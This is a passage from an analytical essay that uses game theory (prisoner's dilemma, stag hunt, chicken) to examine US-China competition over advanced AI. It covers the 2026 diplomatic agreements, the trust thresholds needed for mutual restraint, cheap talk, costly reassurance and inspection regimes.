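China is behind the United States, which gives it a reason to prefer mutual restraint to a race it expects to lose. But Gao's remarks suggest that he sees development as valuable even for a country that doesn't come first. If Beijing agrees, it could prefer that both countries race. Beijing may also object to a slowdown that would keep China in second place, even if it would accept a moratorium.

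### The September agreement and what followed

Xi and President Biden agreed to an official dialogue on AI in 2023, and their governments held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). By mid-September they had made little progress.

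The Washington summit later that month produced two commitments on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same commitments, but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said that both sides had agreed to this term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

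*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the talks should prevent misunderstandings between their systems.

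The American rule on overseas data centres came six days later. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism. Bessent announced a more definite understanding, that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor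 this.

By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel was operating. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The two governments were still talking, though. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

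These agreements are little evidence of how either government would respond to a slowdown. Even two countries in deadlock would want a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. The promise on military AI may be closer to harmony, since each government has reasons to keep control of its weapons whatever the other does. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition over AI.

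Using the incident channel would reveal more than setting it up. A government that reported a serious accident would be admitting a weakness to its main rival, and would probably do so only if it thought the shared danger mattered more. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong suggested that the two countries start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

### Who promotes the idea of a race?

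American companies have spent years telling their government that it is in a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."

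Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this campaign and the policies that companies used it to support. Defence companies wanted more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's request for it rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Other companies cited the race to argue against regulation. Aschenbrenner, whose essay urged America to build computing and energy capacity to beat China, soon started a fund that buys shares in energy and chip companies and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

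None of this shows the idea is wrong. People can profit from a claim they sincerely believe, and Transformer accepts that some of these people have legitimate concerns. Companies weren't the only source of the idea. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed American officials. Transformer may also be biased, since it discloses that its main funder focuses on global catastrophic risks and has paid for some of the policy work the article describes.

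The campaign makes it harder to infer preferences from official statements. An official who calls AI a race may be repeating an argument that helped to win a contract or defeat a bill, without comparing a race between the two countries with restraint by both. If companies had simply supplied the government's preferences, one might expect those preferences to change when the companies changed their message. But when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused.

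That is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the preference for racing no longer depends on those particular companies. The industry is still divided. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competitors, has generally favoured exporting some chips to China, and by mid-September Trump had consulted Jensen Huang, then its chief executive.

### A government isn't a single player

The games treat each country as one decision-maker with one ranking of outcomes, but recent American policy appears divided. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, although he later played down the disagreement. Differing views within the administration have also slowed a plan for the two countries' armed forces to sign a memorandum on preventing accidents.

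Foreign governments can take advantage of such divisions. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Beijing attributes the latest chip restrictions to splits in the Trump administration. She thinks Xi's team needs to negotiate constantly with the friendlier parts of it. A new restriction may therefore reflect which department won an internal argument, and reveal little about how the president ranks the outcomes.

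Suppose an administration has three equally powerful factions and chooses between any two outcomes by majority. One faction has deadlock payoffs, one has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and one has stag hunt payoffs. Two of the three prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and two prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so the administration acts as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. If the prisoner's dilemma faction came to think that racing alone was too dangerous, the administration would switch to stag hunt payoffs. If that faction instead became confident of winning, the administration would switch to deadlock payoffs. A government's ranking can therefore change quickly even if most of its members don't change their minds.

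Disagreements within the Chinese government are harder to see from outside. The security ministry stresses the threat from American models, Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, and an official adviser says development comes first. These statements could be parts of one policy, or signs of a dispute the leadership hasn't settled.

It can be unclear which move a country is making. Amodei and Altman wrote in late 2026 that their companies had slowed their internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. Meanwhile, the American government was promising not to slow down. Private companies set much of the pace in the United States, so the country may show some restraint that its government didn't choose. A government could also promise restraint but be unable to make its companies comply.

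### What conduct would tell the games apart?

An observer could learn more from how a government responds to three situations. In the first, the rival offers a deal that would bind both sides, and without it both would race. In the second, the government has proof that the rival is holding back, but is itself still free to race. In the third, it has proof that the rival will race whatever happens.

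| Game | Offer of a binding deal | Proof that the rival is holding back | Proof that the rival will race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Accepts | Races | Races |
| **Deadlock** | Refuses | Races | Races |
| **Stag hunt** | Accepts | Holds back | Races |
| **Chicken** | Accepts | Races | Holds back |
| **Harmony** | Accepts | Holds back | Holds back |

A verifiable offer is the best way to find out whether a government is in deadlock. If Sacks objects only because nobody can check what China is doing, he should welcome an offer that includes thorough inspections. If the real objection is that America is winning, the administration would refuse even that offer.

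A government with either stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma payoffs would sign a deal that stopped both sides from cheating, because it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. Accepting such a deal therefore wouldn't prove which payoffs it had. To tell the games apart, an observer has to see what a government does when its rival is holding back and it could race without being punished. But in a contest that lasts for years, even a government in a prisoner's dilemma might hold back for fear that its rival would start racing again.

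A refusal can be ambiguous as well. A government might want mutual restraint but fear that inspectors would learn its military secrets, or it might object to the terms. Its next request could help show why it refused. If it asks for less intrusive inspections, secrecy may be the obstacle. If China asked for better access to chips as part of a deal, it might be worried about being left behind. A government that turned down every version, including ones that met its stated objections, would probably prefer racing to mutual restraint, as in the game Deadlock.

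Neither government has publicly faced a clear case of its rival holding back. The slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI was a weak version, and Gao responded that China shouldn't slow its own industry without good reason. But he was speaking as an adviser, and he had little reason to treat the slowdown as American restraint. The companies could reverse it at any time, Beijing had no obvious way to verify it, and Washington was tightening its chip restrictions over the same period.

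## What does a mistaken belief about the rival cost in each game?

Washington and Beijing can each only guess how the other ranks the outcomes, and either could be wrong. Although a rival can exploit a trusting government in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a wrong belief about the rival's move does no harm, because defecting is the better choice whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, a wrong belief can do great harm and may be hard to correct, even though both governments want mutual restraint and only have to find this out.

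### The price of being wrong

The loss from a mistaken belief is how much more a country could have got if it had known the rival's move. This table uses the LessWrong stakes of 1 for victory, −1 for defeat and −9 for disaster. A race carries a 5% risk of disaster in the prisoner's dilemma and 20% in the stag hunt. In chicken, the risk is 5% if one country races and 25% if both do.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
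|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 0.50, 0, −0.45, −1.40 | −1.00, 0, −1.80, −2.60 | 0.50, 0, −2.25, −1.40 |
| Loss from expecting restraint when the rival races | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss from expecting a race when the rival holds back | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the stag hunt, a country that wrongly trusts its rival holds back and gets −2.60, when racing would have got it −1.80. A country that wrongly distrusts its rival races and gets −1.00, when holding back would have got it 0. So even a government that cares only about itself loses slightly more from mistaken distrust (1.00) than from mistaken trust (0.80). Mistaken distrust also lowers the rival's payoff by 2.60.

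In chicken, an overconfident country races against a rival that is also racing and gets −2.25, when it could have yielded and got −1.40. A fearful country yields to a rival that was going to yield too, and gives up the 0.50 it could have had by racing.

Let t be the probability a country assigns to its rival holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing beats holding back by 0.50t + 0.95(1 − t). This is always at least 0.50, so no report about the rival's intentions could change either country's best move. In the stag hunt, holding back beats racing by 1.00t − 0.80(1 − t), which is positive only if t is above about 0.44. Better information can therefore change both countries' moves.

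Suppose a country thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will hold back. In the stag hunt, it races and expects a payoff of −1.48. Learning the rival's move before choosing would raise that to −1.08, so the information is worth 0.40. The same information is worth 0.20 in chicken and nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that holds back while its rival races loses 0.95, slightly more than the 0.80 in the stag hunt. The country's mistake is about its own payoffs rather than the rival's trustworthiness, because it would have done better by racing even if the rival had kept its word.

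Beliefs matter again if the prisoner's dilemma repeats, because each country's restraint then depends on what it thinks the other has done. In the earlier yearly example, with the grim trigger and an 80% chance of another year, a false report of a breach would start a permanent race. The country that believed the report would get 12 in total instead of 15, and its innocent rival would get 9.

The most damaging mistake in a stag hunt is for both countries to wrongly think that the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Both then race and get −1.80, when they could have had 0. They may never discover the error, because each correctly predicted that the other would race.

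### How much trust does restraint need?

A country that holds back expects tR + (1 − t)S, and one that races expects tT + (1 − t)P. In a stag hunt, holding back is better if t is above the trust threshold:

(P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is the loss from trusting a rival that races, and R − T is the loss from distrusting a rival that holds back. The threshold is above 50% if the first loss is larger than the second.

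In the LessWrong model, if losing is as bad as winning is good, P − S equals (1 − p)W and R − T equals p|D| − (1 − p)W. These add up to p|D|, so the threshold is (1 − p)W/(p|D|).

| Chance of disaster in a race | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the estimated danger reaches 10%, but a country's behaviour may hardly change there. A government that raised its estimate from 8% to 12% would go from always racing to racing unless it was at least 81% sure the rival would hold back. In RAND's example, the threshold is similarly high, at 92%, when c is 13, just past the boundary of 12.

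Greater fear of defeat also raises the threshold for cooperating. If the payoff for defeat is −5 instead of −1, a country that puts the danger at 20% has to be 71% sure that its rival will cooperate, instead of 44%.

### The perceptual dilemma

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist S. Plous (1985) argued that the leaders of the Cold War superpowers had misread each other in this way. He concluded that each side most wanted mutual nuclear disarmament but thought the other most wanted to be the only one armed. He drew on a survey of the United States Senate, answers from people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and public declarations by both governments.

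Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. Both countries have stag hunt payoffs, ranking mutual cooperation (R) first and cooperating alone (S) last, but each believes the other ranks defecting alone (T) first. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, he added a survey in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what Soviet and American leaders preferred. He accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but thought a perceptual dilemma had become the better model.

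This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. A senator loses nothing by telling a researcher that he would like both sides to disarm, and saying so makes him look reasonable. The people standing in for Soviet leaders may not have thought as those leaders did. Australian and Israeli politicians could only report how the superpowers looked from outside. Rankings also leave out the sizes of the payoffs, which determine the trust threshold. A leader who only slightly preferred mutual disarmament to being armed alone would need to be almost certain that the other side would disarm before doing so himself.

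The perceptual dilemma fits the AI contest less well, even though Trump and some Chinese commentators attribute selfish motives to the other side. In a perceptual dilemma both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and the American government doesn't appear to. If it doesn't, correcting a mistaken belief about Beijing wouldn't by itself change American policy.

### Why a promise may prove little

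The obvious way to correct a rival's mistaken distrust is to promise to hold back. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts such a promise is worthless. His example, with the moves renamed, was this:

| Aumann's stag hunt | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player who plans to hold back wants the other to do the same, because it then gets 9 instead of 0. A player who plans to race also wants the other to hold back, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. Both would therefore promise to hold back. Aumann, quoted in Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), concludes that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". The AI stag hunt has the same feature. At a 20% risk of disaster, a country that races gets −1.00 if its rival holds back and −1.80 if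 its rival races too, so it has a reason to promise falsely that it will hold back.

Charness tested the argument with 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students, who played for small sums. In each pair, one player could send the other a note saying which move they planned to make. In three versions of the stag hunt, 95% of senders promised to cooperate, and both players cooperated in 86% of pairs. Without notes, both cooperated in only 13% to 21% of pairs, depending on the version. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but both players cooperated in only two of 90 pairs.

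Promises worked well in the stag hunt, although Aumann was right that a player who planned to defect would also promise to cooperate. Most players who promised to cooperate meant it, and their partners expected this.

Governments may find it harder to coordinate through talk. When Charness made senders choose their move before writing the note, the results came closer to Aumann's prediction. A government that arrives at a summit with a secret programme already under way is in the same position, because it is choosing only what to say.

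Charness also describes a less encouraging experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which both players sent messages. They promised to cooperate 81% of the time but did so only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when there were no messages. Even after both had promised, they cooperated only half the time. In a similar game where a player who defected had nothing to gain from the other's cooperation, the figure was 96%. The temptation Aumann described seems to have greatly reduced cooperation.

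### How a small fear can spread

Even a slight chance that the rival is determined to race can start a race between countries that would both rather avoid one. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) shows this with a model of two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, financial or otherwise, but not the other's. A country gains a little if it alone builds, and loses a lot if it alone doesn't. There is a small chance that a country's cost is so low that it would build whatever the other did.

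Suppose the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the gain from building alone is 0.5, and the loss from being the only one not to build is 12. Governments with costs below 0.5 always build, and there is a 5% chance that the rival is one of them, so building is worthwhile for any government with a cost of up to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12, or about 1.1. The chance that the rival will build is therefore about 11%. That makes building worthwhile at costs of up to 1.7, which raises the chance to 17%.

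Repeating this reasoning raises the chance that the rival builds to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. Every government then builds, although 95% of the possible governments would have preferred that neither side did. With costs spread evenly like this, the same thing happens even if the chance of a determined builder is 1% or less.

The spiral continues only if some governments are almost willing to build. If every government outside the first 5% had a cost of at least 5, the spiral would stop at once, because a 5% chance of a determined rival justifies building only at costs up to about 1.1. In the AI race, the danger a government sees in racing corresponds to the cost. A government that puts the risk of disaster at 11% will race if it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival will. The possibility of facing such a government gives those with slightly higher estimates a reason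 to race too.

Baliga and Sjöström point out that the spiral can't occur if both sides know one country's preferences. It might therefore be enough for one government to make its preferences clear. In the example, a country whose cost was known to be 3 would have little to fear, because only a determined builder would build against it. It could therefore hold back, and so could most possible rivals.

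They also find that talk can help indirectly. In their solution, the most peaceful governments send a friendly message, but so do the most aggressive ones, which are determined to build and want to catch a rival unarmed. Governments in between send a hostile message. If both messages are hostile, neither side builds, because each has learned that the other isn't determined to build. If only one is hostile, both build. The governments in between accept this because they care most about matching the rival's move, and a hostile message removes their doubt about what that move will be. If both messages are friendly, peaceful governments risk holding back, which is reasonable as long as governments determined to build are rare.

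Baliga and Sjöström cite President Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later made successful arms control agreements with it. Real governments probably don't follow such a precise code. The model also has a solution in which each side ignores everything the other says. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, so their result doesn't apply if the advantage of being first to advanced AI is large compared with the danger.

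### Reassurance that costs something

A government can make its good intentions easier to believe by doing something that a less trustworthy government wouldn't. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that this works if trustworthy countries will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out Kydd's model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two countries play twice, and the first round is a smaller or larger version of the second. Each country has either stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma payoffs and doesn't know which the other has. In one version of the model, a stag hunt country gets 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for racing alone, 0 for a mutual race and −1 for holding back alone. A prisoner's dilemma country gets 2 for racing alone and 1 for mutual restraint, and its other payoffs are the same.

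With these payoffs, a stag hunt country will hold back in a single round only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will too. Suppose there are two rounds that matter equally, and each country thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the other has stag hunt payoffs. A prisoner's dilemma country expects a payoff of 0.67 if it races at once, but only 0.33 if it holds back first to win the rival's trust and then races, so it doesn't pretend. A stag hunt country expects 0.67 from holding back in the first round and 0.33 from racing. A country that holds back in the first round therefore proves that it has stag hunt payoffs, and two such countries can cooperate in the second.

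If the first round matters only half as much as the second, the untrustworthy country expects 0.50 from pretending and 0.33 from racing at once. It therefore pretends, which makes cooperation in the first round much weaker evidence of trustworthiness. Reassurance works fully in this example only if the first round is between two thirds and twice as important as the second. If trust starts at 10%, the first round must be between 20% and 25% as important as the second. A country facing a very suspicious rival can therefore start with a smaller step, but it has less room for error in choosing the step's size.

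Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for real money. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of players with stag hunt payoffs cooperated most in the second round when the stakes in the first were moderate. A cooperative first move was also better evidence that a player had stag hunt payoffs when it was riskier. Players with those payoffs made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest.

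But people cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When trust started at one in three, pairs who both had stag hunt payoffs still ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that such players could always reassure each other, however suspicious they were at first. Students playing for a dollar may not behave like governments, but Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured the theory, so its partial failure is worth taking seriously.

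For AI, a hotline for reporting accidents probably requires too little sacrifice to reassure anyone. A long halt in training the largest models would be convincing but might be too risky as a first step. Opening a few major data centres to foreign inspectors might be more convincing than a hotline and less risky than a halt. The theory also assumes that countries can find a first step that matters without settling the contest. Such a step is harder to find if a single training run could put one country permanently ahead.

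### Making it safer to be deceived

A country can also lower the trust threshold by reducing the harm it would suffer if its rival cheated. In the stag hunt with a 20% risk of disaster, raising S from −2.60 to −2.00 lowers the threshold from 44% to 17%.

Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives states into conflict more than anything else does. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble in Europe because the sea protected it. Austria had powerful neighbours and would already be in grave danger by the time an enemy's intentions were clear, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs.

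American scientists and officials had a similar disagreement about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Much of the argument about AI repeats this dispute. Someone who thinks a country could recover from a rival's head start will accept restraint on much weaker evidence than someone who thinks it couldn't.

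A country could make deception less harmful by strengthening its defences against cyberattack, or by keeping enough chips and trained staff ready to restart development quickly. But a rival might see a large reserve of idle chips as preparation for cheating. Jervis warns that overwhelming strength doesn't solve the problem, because a country made safe that way can exploit others. He prefers a situation where a country can survive being cheated but would still suffer badly if cooperation broke down.

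A government can also gain by making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts thought both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. By the same reasoning, if American chip restrictions make China more afraid of being left behind, they may also make it less willing to risk holding back. But a more secure China would be harder to coerce, and the United States may not want to give up that ability.

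### Verification instead of trust

Inspections can take the place of trust if they reveal a breach early enough for the other country to respond. Suppose each country has a chance v of catching the other's breach in time, and that both then race on equal terms. A country that cheats gets P instead of T if its rival catches it, and a country that catches a cheat gets P instead of S. With the LessWrong stakes, this multiplies the trust threshold by 1 − v:

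| Chance of disaster in a race | No inspections | Half of breaches caught in time | 90% caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | 21% |
| 12% | 81% | 41% | 8% |
| 20% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 6% | 1% |

In the first row, where the risk of disaster is 5%, knowing the rival's move is useless on its own, but inspections make cheating less attractive because the other country can respond in time. Once each country catches more than about 53% of breaches in time, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint and the game becomes a stag hunt. Sacks complains that the United States can neither trust China nor verify what it does, but solving the verification problem would greatly reduce the trust problem.

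Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement along these lines. The two countries would agree on early signs of danger, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and would slow or pause particular work when those signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side would rather comply. She also writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, even that confidence wouldn't make restraint rational.

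*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, recommends a narrower form of cooperation. It calls the contest a prisoner's dilemma and argues that the two countries can work together to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents without trusting each other or slowing down. This is plausible, because a country can benefit from containing such an incident whether or not its rival is racing. But the fears the article describes, that China will catch up or fall further behind, fit a stag hunt just as well.

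Inspections can cause harm by raising false alarms. Suppose a country is 80% sure that its rival is holding back, and inspections catch 90% of breaches but also report a breach in 10% of cases where there is none. A clean report raises the country's confidence to 97%, and an alarm lowers it to 31%. At a 20% risk of disaster, the country needs to be at least 44% sure to hold back, so after an alarm it races, despite the 31% chance that its rival is innocent. If it waits for a second, independent inspection and that one finds nothing, its confidence returns to 80%. An agreement should therefore leave time to check an alarm before anyone responds.

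It may also help if both governments see the same reports. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model (*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, 2025), public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. If Beijing knows that it has been wrongly accused after an inspection, it can explain itself and interpret Washington's reaction correctly. If the accusation is secret, the reaction looks like unprovoked aggression.

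### When the rival's game is unknown

A government may not know which game its rival is playing. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* treats the prisoner's dilemma as an extreme case of the stag hunt or chicken, in which hostility is so great that fighting is always the better choice. Even if such hostility is unlikely, a peaceful government may be unable to rule out that its rival is this hostile, or that its rival thinks the same of it.

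A country with stag hunt payoffs may race even if it thinks its rival probably wants mutual restraint and, if so, would probably trust it, because the two probabilities multiply. Suppose the United States has stag hunt payoffs and puts the risk of disaster at 20%, so it will hold back only if it sees at least a 44% chance that China will too. It thinks there is a 60% chance that China also has stag hunt payoffs and a 40% chance that it has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, in which case China will race. Even with stag hunt payoffs, China will hold back only if it trusts the United States, and the United States puts the chance of that at 70%. The chance that China will hold back is therefore 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so the United States races.

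The United States could avoid the second doubt by holding back first, in a way that China could verify. China would then hold back too if it had stag hunt payoffs, but race if it had prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The United States' expected payoff would be 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × −2.60 = −1.04, compared with −1.80 if both countries raced. In this example, holding back first is better than both racing if the chance that China has stag hunt payoffs is above 31%.

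Holding back first is less attractive if the alternative to China having stag hunt payoffs is that it has chicken payoffs, because China would then race against a United States that held back but yield to one that had committed to racing. The United States would have to be about 47% sure that China had stag hunt payoffs before holding back was the better first move.

Going first is still risky. According to Jervis, British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. In 1935 they signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. They knew his true military strength was hard to judge, as Baliga and Sjöström note, but felt that trusting him was worth the risk.
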